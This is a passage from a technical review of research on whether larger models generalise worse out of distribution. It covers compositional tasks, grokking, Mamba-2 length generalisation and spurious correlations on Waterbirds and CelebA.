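The data results also limit what we can conclude from comparing models of different depths. Qin and colleagues raised the success rate from zero in 50 runs to a clear majority by changing the training data, without adding parameters. If the training data had contained only right-branching statements, researchers comparing depths might have found no successes at any depth and concluded that size was irrelevant.

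### A ninefold size range on COGS

Question formation has one pair of competing rules, while compositional generalisation more broadly means understanding new combinations of familiar parts. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, tested this with a task in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

meaning that x₁ is a cat and is the one doing the smiling in event x₂.

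The training data have deliberate gaps. For example, "hedgehog" appears as the subject of a sentence but never as the object, and the OOD test includes sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 kinds of gap, with 1,000 test sentences each. In 18 of them, the word and the structure both appear in training, but never together. The other three require new structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than any in training.

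In a follow-up experiment, Kim and Linzen trained transformers of three sizes, with five seeds each. The table lists the smallest at 5.3 million parameters, the figure in their own table, but their text has 4.5 million. Each score is the share of formulas that the model got exactly right.

| Parameters | ID test accuracy | Mean OOD accuracy | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 million | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
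| 9.5 million | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 45 million | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The largest model has the lowest average, but five runs are too few to establish a decline. Its average is 0.17 below the smallest model's, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.13. Kim and Linzen also warn that the largest model's average is hard to interpret because its runs vary so much.

The variation may be the more interesting result. Scores can't be negative, so with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.26, at least one of the five runs must have scored about 0.46 or more, well above the average of either smaller model. The other four must have averaged less than 0.15. As with the six-layer question-formation models, the larger size seems to produce both better and worse runs, though one good run is weak evidence.

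Extra data had a much clearer effect. Many of the gaps depend on a word that appears in a single training example. When Kim and Linzen gave 100 examples of each such word instead of one, the OOD accuracy of the 9.5-million-parameter model rose from 0.35 to 0.63. Accuracy stayed at zero on the three kinds of gap that need new structures, which more examples of a word do not provide.

The stopping rule could also have affected the size comparison. Kim and Linzen stopped each run once its validation loss had not improved for 2,500 steps. If OOD accuracy on COGS also improves late, they may have stopped before the improvement, possibly at a different stage for each size. Murty and colleagues cite Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), who found that longer training helped on compositional tasks.

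These totals also don't separate depth from width. *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2024) separates them by varying depth at a fixed parameter count, so its deeper models are narrower. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary of the evidence, deeper models often generalise better on compositional tasks, but a shallower, wider model may be preferable on a fixed compute budget.

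If models differ in depth but have the same number of parameters, any benefit of depth can't come from having more parameters. The same design would help explain the inverted U in question formation, where generalisation improves and then worsens as depth and parameter count rise together. If generalisation still fell beyond the best depth when parameter count was fixed, depth would be responsible for the fall.

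### Two facts that a model knows but can't combine

In some compositional tasks, increasing model size does not seem to help. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to combine two facts without writing out intermediate steps. Given that Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, the model should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with 1964.

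They used artificial facts so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. Their main setting had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 single facts. They assigned 5% of these to the OOD group. The training data contained every single fact, including the OOD ones, and many two-fact combinations built from the other 95%. The ID test used new combinations from that 95%, and the OOD test used combinations of OOD facts, which the model had seen only singly.

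An eight-layer model fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps, when its ID accuracy had not yet exceeded 9.2%. ID accuracy kept improving and was almost perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps, but OOD accuracy showed no sign of rising after 2 million steps. Larger models learned in fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same way, so models of every size tried eventually mastered ID combinations but never OOD ones.

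Wang, Yue and colleagues found the reason by replacing the model's internal states with states from other inputs and checking whether its answer changed. The lower layers look up the first fact, which gives Michelle. The upper layers use Michelle and the second relation to look up 1964. The lower and upper layers have separate weights, so the model needs a copy of its facts in each.

Storing an OOD fact in the upper layers doesn't reduce training loss, because no training example uses that fact as the second step. On OOD questions, the lower layers still found the right intermediate entity, but the upper layers had no fact to look up. A larger model has more room for second copies, but storing them still wouldn't reduce its training loss.

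They tested this account by making the last four layers reuse the weights of the first four, so that both lookups draw on the same store of facts. OOD accuracy then rose, though much more slowly than ID accuracy. The change halves the number of separate layer parameters, so here a smaller model of the same depth generalises better. The benefit comes from reusing weights, as it did for the looped models.

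An ordinary transformer also generalised OOD on a different task that used two facts: deciding which of two entities had the higher value of some attribute, such as age. The model learned to look up both values at the same time in its lower layers. It needed only one copy of each fact, and it handled facts from the OOD group as well as it handled the others.

These results also explain why ID accuracy improves so late. A model can memorise every combination in the training data, or it can store two copies of the single facts and combine them. If φ is the number of training combinations per single fact, memorising requires 1 + φ stored items per fact and combining requires at most 2. At φ = 7.2, memorising therefore requires 8.2 items per fact. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, favours the solution that needs less storage.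 Consistent with this, models learned to combine facts sooner when weight decay was increased.

### Memorising speeds up faster than generalising

So model size affects how quickly training finds a solution, even where it doesn't affect OOD accuracy. If size speeds up some solutions more than others, it could also affect which solution a model has when training stops. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured this for division modulo a prime p. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of all possible divisions and tested them on the other half.

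They measured two times for each size. The generalisation time is the number of passes over the data (epochs) until the model gets 99% of the held-out divisions right. The memorisation time is the number of epochs until a model of the same size fits 99% of an equally large set of random answers, which it can only do by memorising. The results roughly followed two formulas:

generalisation time = A·pᵃ / Pᵇ  
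memorisation time = B·exp(γK / CP)

where P is the number of parameters, K the information in the training answers in bits, and C the amount that the models can store, about 0.785 bits per parameter. The fitted values of the other constants are A = 8.02 × 10⁸, a = −0.452, b = 1.11, B = 2.94 and γ = 15.5.

For p = 113, the formulas give approximately these times:

| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
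|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 3,700 | 220 |
| 200,000 | 210 | 120 |
| 300,000 | 51 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 7 | 21 |

Memorisation time and generalisation time both fall as models grow, but memorisation time falls much faster at first, and the two are equal at around 250,000 parameters. Below that size, models should generalise without a delay, and above it they should memorise first and generalise later. Storage capacity alone can't explain this threshold, since about 55,000 parameters are enough to store all the training answers.

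Song and Ye compared the size at which the measured times crossed with the size at which all ten seeds first showed delayed generalisation. Across ten primes, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988. Delayed generalisation typically appeared at a size about a third smaller than the crossing, so the crossing ranks the primes better than it predicts the exact size.

The relation may change direction again at larger sizes. In the formula, memorisation time can't fall below B, whereas generalisation time keeps falling, so the curves eventually cross a second time. The range between the two crossings narrows for larger primes, and the formulas predict that it disappears at about p = 168. This prediction was only roughly right, since Song and Ye still found sizes with a consistent delay at p = 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

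Whether larger models look worse therefore depends on when training stops. In the table, the million-parameter model is ahead after 30 epochs at p = 113 because it is the only one that has generalised. But if training stops as soon as a model fits its training data, larger models may have memorised the data without yet generalising. Stopping early could therefore lower large models' scores on a task like COGS, but it can't explain why the 8- and 10-layer models failed at question formation, since they trained for the full 300,000 steps.

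### A U-shaped curve on knowledge graphs

Long training can also make larger models worse. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each link two entities by a relation. They tested whether the models could infer missing links. For example, if the graph records that A is B's father and B is C's father, the model should work out that A is C's grandfather.

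One of the graphs, FB15K-237, has 310,116 facts about 14,505 real entities. As models grew, training loss fell steadily, but test loss after long training fell and then rose, giving a U-shaped curve. The pattern was clearest when random numbers replaced the names, so that a model could learn nothing from them.

The rise is an effect of overfitting. When Wang, Tan and colleagues compared each model at its best point in training, models above a certain size could match the loss reached at that size but not lower it. They call this the optimal size. It shrank at first with more training, then settled.

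The optimal size depends on the graph. To predict it, they defined the graph search entropy, which measures how much information a random walk through the graph produces:

H(G) = Nₑ(log λ + Hʳ)

Here Nₑ is the number of entities, λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which entities are linked, and Hʳ is the average uncertainty about which relation the walk follows next. A graph with more entities, or with more possible routes from each one, has a higher entropy. Across the artificial graphs, the optimal model size rose by about 124 parameters per bit of entropy, and a straight line explained 85% of the variation. The same line also gave roughly the optimal size for FB15K-237.

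In this experiment longer training eventually hurt the larger models, whereas in the two-fact experiment it led to the general solution. Weight decay is one possible reason. Wang, Yue and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, but Wang, Tan and colleagues set it to zero, so their training included no explicit pressure to replace memorised answers with something more compact. The tasks also differ in many other ways. Repeating the knowledge-graph runs with weight decay would be a fairly easy way to test this explanation.

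Neither the division experiment nor the knowledge-graph experiment tests OOD generalisation. The held-out divisions come from the same table as the training ones, and the missing links come from the same graph. The results suggest one way size could change the solution training reaches, but they do not show that size affects accuracy on shifted data.

Question formation would be a good task for testing for such an effect because its competing solutions are known. Researchers could train models of 2 to 10 layers on data that strongly favour the linear rule, then on data that favour the hierarchical one, and measure how long the models take to learn each rule. If extra layers sped up learning of the linear rule more than learning of the hierarchical one, that could help explain why the deepest models rarely generalise.

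## Recurrent language models whose memory is too large for their training length

A recurrent network applies the same update to every token, so in principle it can read text of any length. One LSTM kept computing parity on sequences far longer than those it trained on. But on ordinary text, recurrent language models often break down when the text is much longer than any they trained on, and larger models can break down more badly. The main explanation concerns the size of their memory, which usually grows with parameter count but is a separate quantity.

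### A memory of fixed size

Mamba-2, a recurrent architecture from 2024, keeps all its information about the preceding text in a state, a set of numbers whose size never changes. (A transformer stores something for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text.) Each layer divides its state among several heads. At token t, a head updates its part of the state, h, and produces an output, y:

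hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here x is the content to store, B is its address, and C is the address from which the head reads. The model computes all three from the text, along with the step size Δ. The decay factor αₜ = exp(−Δₜeᴬ), where A is a trained weight, is the fraction of the old state kept at each token, and it lies between 0 and 1. If α is always 0.999, a token's contribution falls to 37% after 1,000 tokens, and the state never holds more than about 1,000 tokens' worth of content. If α is almost exactly 1, the contributions keep accumulating.

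The parameter count excludes the state, because parameters stay fixed after training while the state normally starts at zero for each new text and changes with every token. The 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 has a state of about 12.9 million numbers. Doubling the length of its address vectors, B and C, would double the state but increase the parameter count by only about 3%, because all the heads in a layer share the weights that compute these vectors.

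### Larger models fail more steeply

In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the released Mamba-2 models, which they describe as trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens. The models' loss rose sharply on much longer texts, and the larger models' loss rose more.

These models perform differently on in-distribution data, with larger models usually having lower loss at the training length. The lowest achievable loss is unknown because nobody can predict text perfectly. The result is therefore evidence about how size could harm length generalisation, but it doesn't directly show whether size predicts generalisation among models with saturated scores.

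Passkey retrieval, in which the model has to find a five-digit number hidden in a long stretch of repetitive filler, comes closer to the case where every model already fits the training and test data. All the Mamba-2 models except the smallest, with 130 million parameters, were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens. Beyond 16,000 tokens, accuracy was poor or zero at every size, so the test could hardly distinguish the models by size there either.

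They failed even when the number was near the end of the text. A model that had merely forgotten the beginning would still have found it, so the older tokens must have been interfering with the newer ones. The update rule shows how. To retrieve token s, a head reads from its address, Bₛ, and gets the stored content plus an error:

error = Σ αᵢ:ₜ (Bₛ·Bᵢ) Δᵢxᵢ, summed over all other tokens i

where αᵢ:ₜ is the product of the decay factors since token i. The error would vanish if all the addresses were perpendicular, but they have 128 dimensions, so at most 128 of them can be. After that, a head has to let older tokens decay to keep the error small.

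### Evidence that the models don't learn to forget

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the first token's contribution remained after 8,000 tokens. In three of the first eight heads in one layer of the 370-million-parameter model, more than 99.7% remained. At that rate, roughly 70% would remain after a million tokens.

They then made the model forget older tokens without retraining it. One method multiplied every decay factor by 0.9999, which cuts a token's contribution to 45% of what it would otherwise be after 8,000 tokens and 4% after 32,000. It also weakened new contributions by a quarter. The other method used a sliding window and subtracted the contribution of every token outside it, which can be calculated exactly from the update rule. Both methods reduced the rise in loss on long texts, though the first made predictions on short texts worse. The improvement from the sliding window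 is good evidence that old content caused much of the rise in loss.

A model can also lose the ability to forget during training. When Chen and colleagues trained a 370-million-parameter model from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens, early versions could retrieve passkeys from longer texts. With more training, accuracy rose on texts of up to 512 tokens and fell on longer ones. This is the reverse of the grammar experiments, where transformers learned the hierarchical rule long after their in-distribution scores had stopped improving.

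The proposed explanation is that the state is overparameterised for the training length. If the state can hold a whole training sequence without much interference, forgetting doesn't reduce training loss, and keeping everything may reduce it slightly. A larger state can hold more, so forgetting only becomes useful with longer training sequences.

### A minimum training length

This explanation predicts a minimum training length for each state size. Chen and colleagues trained Mamba-2 models of several sizes on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens, then fed them texts of a million tokens. They counted a model as having learned to forget if its loss never exceeded twice its highest loss within the training length. The minimum training length followed a straight line:

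T_forget = 5.172N − 4.469

The units that fit their numbers are thousands of tokens for T_forget and millions of state values for N. They also measured the longest text from which a model retrieved passkeys with over 95% accuracy, after training at various lengths. That grew exponentially:

T_recall = 4.756(1.365ᴺ − 1) − 0.742

The formulas give these values for their models:

| Parameters | State size | Minimum training length (tokens) | Longest passkey text (tokens) |
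|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million | 0.8 million | below zero | 600 |
| 47 million | 1.6 million | 3,800 | 2,300 |
| 85 million | 2.4 million | 7,900 | 4,500 |
| 130 million | 4.8 million | 20,400 | 15,700 |
| 370 million | 12.9 million | 62,200 | 258,000 |

The effect of model size depends on the training length. At 8,000 tokens, the formula predicts that only the three smallest models learn to forget. At 64,000, all five do, and the largest can retrieve a passkey from much longer text than the others can. But passkey retrieval is an easy test of memory, because the filler repeats and the amount to remember barely grows with length.

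The straight line has an R² above 0.999, but it is fitted to at most five model sizes and predicts an impossible negative training length for the smallest. For a 780-million-parameter model with a state of 19.3 million numbers, it predicts a minimum training length of about 95,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues found that this model still generalised poorly when trained on lengths below 128,000 tokens, and they lacked the resources to train on longer ones. Their result is consistent with the line only if they tested no lengths between 95,000 and 128,000 tokens.

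The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of state size from that of parameter count. Chen and colleagues varied the number and width of layers, which changes both, and kept the address length at 128. Across the five models in the table, state size and parameter count have a squared correlation of about 0.996, so a straight line in parameter count would fit almost as well. The reason to prefer state size is the proposed mechanism.

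### States that training never reaches

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, also found that larger models need longer training sequences, but they explain the failure differently. Every training sequence starts from a state of zeros, so the model is trained only on states that arise within the training length, and longer texts produce states outside that range. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. They give 2,048 as the training length for the released models, while Chen and colleagues give 8,000 for the same models.

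If unfamiliar states are the problem, training could start from more varied states without using longer sequences. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tried several ways of doing this in 100 extra training steps:

| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slight improvement | failed | failed |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | large improvement | large improvement | failed |
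| Final state from another text | worked up to 32,000 tokens | worked up to 32,000 | worked up to 32,000 |

The last method is called state passing. With 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training, it extended the length the models could handle from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Carrying the state between consecutive pieces of the same text worked about as well. The larger models needed more realistic starting states, perhaps because their states have more complex dependencies that independent noise doesn't reproduce. With real starting states, the difference between sizes disappeared on this test.

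State passing changes neither the state size nor the training sequence length, so an oversized state does not permanently prevent length generalisation. The minimum length that Chen and colleagues measured must therefore depend partly on their training method. Other training choices matter too. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that an 85-million-parameter model failed on longer texts only after more than about 13 billion training tokens, and that a longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises, made a 45-million-parameter model worse.

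Learned forgetting could still be part of how state passing works, since a model that starts with a full state would benefit from clearing it. To measure how much old text matters, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's next-token probabilities given the full text with those given only the recent part. Removing the earliest tokens changed the 1.3-billion-parameter model's predictions much less after state passing than before, when the effect was large. The values in the state were larger after state passing at almost all positions, but their distribution stayed steadier as the text grew, so large values alone can't explain the failure.

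The repaired models can use information from beyond their training length. After fine-tuning on passkey texts of 2,048 tokens, with realistic noise in the starting state, the 780-million-parameter model retrieved passkeys perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens.

The two papers still conflict on one point. Chen and colleagues carried the state from each training sequence to the next, in chains of 12, but still found a minimum training length. This may be because their test used a million tokens, while the state-passing experiments used 32,000 or 128,000. Testing state passing on a million tokens at several model sizes would show whether the minimum reappears.

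Other papers propose further causes. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) traces the failure to the weights that set the decay and reduces it by rescaling them after training. *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models* (Jiang, 2026) examines how training signals from later tokens reach earlier states. In one test, a recurrent model stored 128 pairs of items and then answered more and more queries about them. Trained on sequences of 1,000 tokens, it was only 25.6% accurate at 128,000, although the number of pairs had not changed. Rescaling the training signals raised this to 41.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the rescaling because Jiang chose the settings on the same test lengths, but it suggests that the amount of stored information is not the only cause of the failure.

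### Changing the state size by itself

A direct test would vary the state size while holding parameter count fixed. *Mamba-3* (2026) compares 440-million-parameter models with three state sizes, but it measures how well they predict text, not how they handle longer inputs. In a separate comparison of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, Mamba-3 kept working on longer texts where Mamba-2 got worse, which shows that architecture matters at a fixed parameter count.

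*Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) makes a similar comparison between three models that each have 3 billion parameters and generate text in blocks. All three were nearly perfect at retrieving passkeys in distribution, within their training length of 1,024 tokens. At about twice that length, the model built on attention scored 12%, a hybrid 53% and one built on Mamba 76%. At 16 times the training length, the Mamba model still scored 22% and the attention model scored zero.

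In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) varied state size and depth separately in the original Mamba. Their models read small patches of a handwritten character and then reconstructed the whole image. More layers gave better reconstructions, but at every depth and state size the models collapsed once they read more than about four times as many patches as in training. Only longer training sequences moved that limit. Rathjens and colleagues say they could not reproduce the effect of an oversized state. Their models were tiny, with a default width of 16 and an address length of 8, so their result doesn't rule out the effect in language models.

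In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of state sizes. They trained Mamba and S4D, an older recurrent architecture, to give each position in a sequence one of 256 labels. The labels repeat every 512 positions and don't depend on the tokens, which are random. Training covered 2,048 positions, and the OOD test continued beyond them. The table shows error rates as ID / OOD, averaged over three seeds, for three values of the state dimension. Random guessing gives an error of 99.6%.

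| Model and position signal | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, repeating every 512 positions | 0.2% / 0.2% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| S4D, repeating every 512 positions | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% | 1.5% / 1.9% |
| Mamba, learned separately for each position | 0.0% / 99.5% | 0.0% / 99.3% | 0.0% / 99.2% |
| S4D, learned separately for each position | 0.0% / 99.4% | 0.0% / 99.4% | 0.0% / 99.2% |
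| Mamba, none | 92.1% / 98.9% | 92.4% / 99.2% | 91.4% / 99.0% |
| S4D, none | 0.0% / 0.0% | 79.4% / 81.5% | 98.0% / 98.9% |

With either position signal, OOD error hardly depends on state size. The models with learned positions are a clear saturated case, since all of them are perfect on ID data. State size has little chance to affect their OOD error, however, because training never adjusts the signals for later positions and all the models perform at chance there. With the repeating signal, later positions look the same as ones seen in training, and almost any model succeeds.

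The task also can't test the idea that old tokens overload the memory, because the right answer never depends on the tokens. State size makes a large difference only for S4D without a position signal, where the smallest state gives perfect scores and the largest scores close to chance. But the models with larger states also fail on in-distribution data, so they have not learned the task.

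## Photographs with misleading backgrounds

An image classifier can fail even on a kind of picture that was in its training data, if that kind was rare. The standard test for this is Waterbirds, in which a model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite photographs. Each image shows a bird cut from one photograph collection and pasted onto a background from another, usually an ocean or lake for waterbirds and a forest for landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

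The background is a spurious cue because it usually matches the label but doesn't determine it. To see how much a model relies on it, researchers split the images into four groups by bird type and background, then report the model's accuracy on its worst group. This is the worst-group accuracy, and the worst-group error is 100% minus it. Average accuracy can be high even when a model fails on a rare group. If the groups appear in their training proportions, a model that misclassifies every waterbird on land and nothing else still scores 98.8%. Worst-group accuracy is in effect an OOD score for a shift that makes the rare group common.

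### Larger models do worse when rare groups get extra weight

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size on Waterbirds and CelebA in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits. The model has to recognise blond hair, with gender as the spurious cue, and fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men. For CelebA, they trained ResNet10 image classifiers with widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and trained linear classifiers on 1 to 10,000 random features of the network's output.

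The main experiments used reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that all four groups count equally. Others used plain training, which weights every example equally. The table shows worst-group test errors.

| Data | Training | Best small model | Models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | reweighted | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | reweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
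| CelebA | plain | above 50% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds | plain | about 44% | about 44% |

Average test error fell as the models grew, with or without reweighting. Without reweighting, it fell to 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, so in-distribution accuracy was high but not quite saturated.

The best small models did not fit their training data. The CelebA model had a width of 1 and misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, while the Waterbirds model had 90 random features and misclassified 17.7%. The increase in error therefore comes largely from models becoming large enough to fit the training data, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of size among models that all fit it. In a simulation, the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

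### Memorising the exceptions

Reweighting makes mistakes on the rare groups add more to the loss, so a small model, which can't fit every training image, has to rely mostly on the bird rather than the background. A large model can fit every image whichever feature it relies on, so the result depends on which exact fit training produces.

Sagawa and colleagues analyse this in a linear model with three kinds of input. The core feature (the bird) equals the label y = ±1 plus noise of variance σ²_core. The spurious feature (the background) equals a = ±1 plus noise of variance σ²_spu, where a = y in the majority groups and a = −y in the minority groups. The remaining N features are pure noise, and their squares sum to about σ²_noise for each image.

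When N is large, the noise features of different images are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore memorise a training image, meaning that it changes its score on that image by adding a multiple of the image's noise features to its weights, with almost no effect on other images. To raise the score by m, the multiple must be m/σ²_noise, which adds m²/σ²_noise to the squared norm of the weights.

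Training a linear classifier for a long time without a penalty moves it toward the smallest weights that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side, a version of the minimum-norm solution for classification. Reweighting the images doesn't change this solution, because every image has to meet the same requirement whatever its weight in the loss. This is why reweighting helps small models but not large ones.

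A constructed example shows how the costs compare. Suppose the spurious feature has no noise, and σ²_core and σ²_noise are both 1. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the background scores 1 on every majority image and −1 on every minority image. It must raise each minority score by 2, at a cost of 4, so its squared norm is 1 + 4n_min, where n_min is the number of minority images. A model that uses only the bird treats all groups alike, but the noise in that feature forces it to memorise images from every group. With the best choice of weight, this costs about 0.46 per image. For 3,000 training images:

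| Minority images | Squared norm using the background | Squared norm using the bird |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 121 | about 1,390 |
| 300 | 1,201 | about 1,390 |
| 600 | 2,401 | about 1,390 |

A model that uses the background and memorises the exceptions has a smaller norm than one that uses the bird when there are 30 or 300 exceptions, but a larger norm when there are 600. The actual minimum-norm solution can combine the two features, and the proof by Sagawa and colleagues covers such combinations.

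The theorem has strict conditions. It requires at least 100 minority examples, at least 2,000 majority examples per minority example, σ²_core of at least 1, and σ²_spu of at most 1/(16 log(100n_maj)), where n_maj is the number of majority examples. With 100 minority examples, that means at least 200,000 majority examples and a σ²_spu of at most about 0.004. The noise features must also be short enough that memorising requires large weights, with σ²_noise at most n_maj/600². Under these conditions, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. A reweighted model with unlimited data and no noise features can have a worst-group error below one quarter.

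Waterbirds has one waterbird on land for every 85 or so other images, which is far from the required imbalance. But the simulations show the same effect under milder conditions. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, and a core feature 100 times as noisy as the spurious one, worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for large ones. Larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were balanced or when the spurious feature was sufficiently noisy compared with the core feature.

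This suggests discarding majority examples until all the groups are the same size. If the constructed example keeps its 300 minority images and only 300 majority images, using the bird requires about 277 units. The background now matches the label only half the time, so using it requires no fewer units than memorising all 600 images, which takes 600.

Subsampling also worked on the photographs, although it kept only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On the subsampled data, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors. A large model trained on the subsampled CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same.

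A strong penalty on large weights also reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models, but they then stopped fitting all their training data. Under plain training, the penalty barely changed worst-group error or even increased it. Bombari and Mondelli prove that in plain linear regression, the penalty that gives the lowest ID error lies in a range where increasing the penalty makes the model rely more on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty on ID data can therefore favour a model that uses the background.

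### Why Pham and colleagues found no harm

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, reached a more favourable conclusion about size. They used plain training throughout because people often don't know which groups their data contain. They varied the depth and width of several families of image classifiers and of BERT, starting from pretrained weights or from scratch, and trained each model until it fitted nearly all its training data.

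Larger models did not have lower worst-group accuracy than smaller ones in any of these comparisons. For models trained from scratch, size made no clear difference. Larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds, where a ResNet152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a ResNet18. They also did better on MultiNLI (the MNLI sentence pairs from the BERT experiment), where the spurious cue was a negation word in the second sentence. On CelebA, larger pretrained models did about as well as smaller ones.

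Most of the disagreement comes from reweighting. Sagawa and colleagues also found poor worst-group error at every model size under plain training, so the two sets of results agree where the training method is the same. Reweighting makes small models much better, so larger models do worse by comparison. Later descriptions sometimes miss this distinction. For example, *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) attributes the harmful trend to plain training.

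Pretraining probably explains why size helped in some of Pham and colleagues' experiments. A larger pretrained network may recognise birds better, which in the linear model would correspond to a less noisy core feature. Adding random features to the output of a fixed ResNet-18 lets the classifier memorise more but gives it no new information about the image. When Pham and colleagues repeated the random-feature experiment with plain training, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell at first, then stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 features.

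A larger model can do no worse than a smaller one and still perform poorly. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% on Waterbirds for plain training, compared with 84.6% in earlier work for group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. They recommend group DRO when those labels are available, and larger pretrained models when they aren't.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, studied regression where the same input has a different correct answer in each group. Adding random features generally reduced minority-group error or left it stable. In ordinary linear regression, though, adding parameters could increase that error, and Maity and colleagues moved to random features partly because the linear result didn't match experiments. Their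 setting also differs from Waterbirds, where the bird determines the right answer in every group.

### Balancing the classes as models grow

LaBonte and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of size among models that all fit their training data. They fine-tuned image and language models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, using three seeds per setting, and marked the size at which each family reached 100% training accuracy. They also balanced the classes, which requires class labels (waterbird or landbird) but not group labels.

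With suitable balancing, larger models generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points among models that interpolated. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as models grew. With suitable balancing, it kept improving beyond the interpolation threshold on Waterbirds and CelebA, but fell slightly on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that models classify as toxic or not.

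The right method depends on which class contains the rare examples. Discarding data from the larger class helps on CelebA because blond men are in the smaller class, so none of them are discarded. On Waterbirds, the larger class is landbirds, so the same method discards most of the few landbirds on water and makes the worst group harder to classify. Sampling the smaller class more often avoids discarding data, but on CelebA and CivilComments it made worst-group accuracy collapse over long training, probably because the models overfitted the few examples they saw repeatedly.

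LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the pretrained ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. With balancing, increasing model size helped much more on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but didn't change the effect of size. These results support using larger pretrained models, but they don't isolate the effect of parameter count, because the quality of the pretrained features also changes with size.

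### A theorem about every rule that fits the data

Sagawa's argument requires that training find the minimum-norm solution, so a different training method might avoid the problem. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no method that always fits all the training data with some margin can avoid it.

In their model, each input is a list of d numbers with mean y(μ_c + θμ_s) and independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. Here y = ±1 is the label, μ_c is the core direction, and μ_s is a perpendicular spurious direction. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets how the spurious cue relates to the label. The training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals, with different values of θ, and the learning method is given each example's environment. The robust error is the error at the worst possible θ.

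A linear classifier with weights w makes a mistake with probability

error(θ) = Q((w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖))

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. If w·μ_s is positive and at least as large as w·μ_c, the bracket is zero or negative at θ = −1, so the robust error is at least one half.

To exclude odd cases, such as a classifier with a special exception for each training example, the theorem requires a margin. Every training example must satisfy

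y(w·x)/‖w‖ > γ√(σ²d)

for some γ > 0. The theorem takes θ = 1 in the first environment and a value that isn't too negative in the second. For any γ up to 1/(4√N), where N is the total number of examples, it shows that some signal strengths, noise level and dimension d make all of the following true with high probability:

- A method that doesn't always fit its training data achieves a robust error below any chosen target.
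- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, fits all the data with a margin above 1/(4√N).
- Any linear classifier learned from the data that fits them with margin γ has a robust error of at least one half.

A classifier with weights w = μ_c ignores the cue and can still fit every example. But the training data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from the other classifiers that fit them.

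The proof has two steps. In high dimensions, any part of w that isn't a combination of the training inputs is essentially a random guess at the core and spurious directions, so it has almost no effect. That leaves w = Σβᵢyᵢxᵢ. To fit the examples from the first environment with a margin, w must give them a certain total weight, and each of them brings in μ_s along with μ_c. As a result, w·μ_s/w·μ_c is at least roughly

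(r_s²/r_c²) · N₁γ/√N₂

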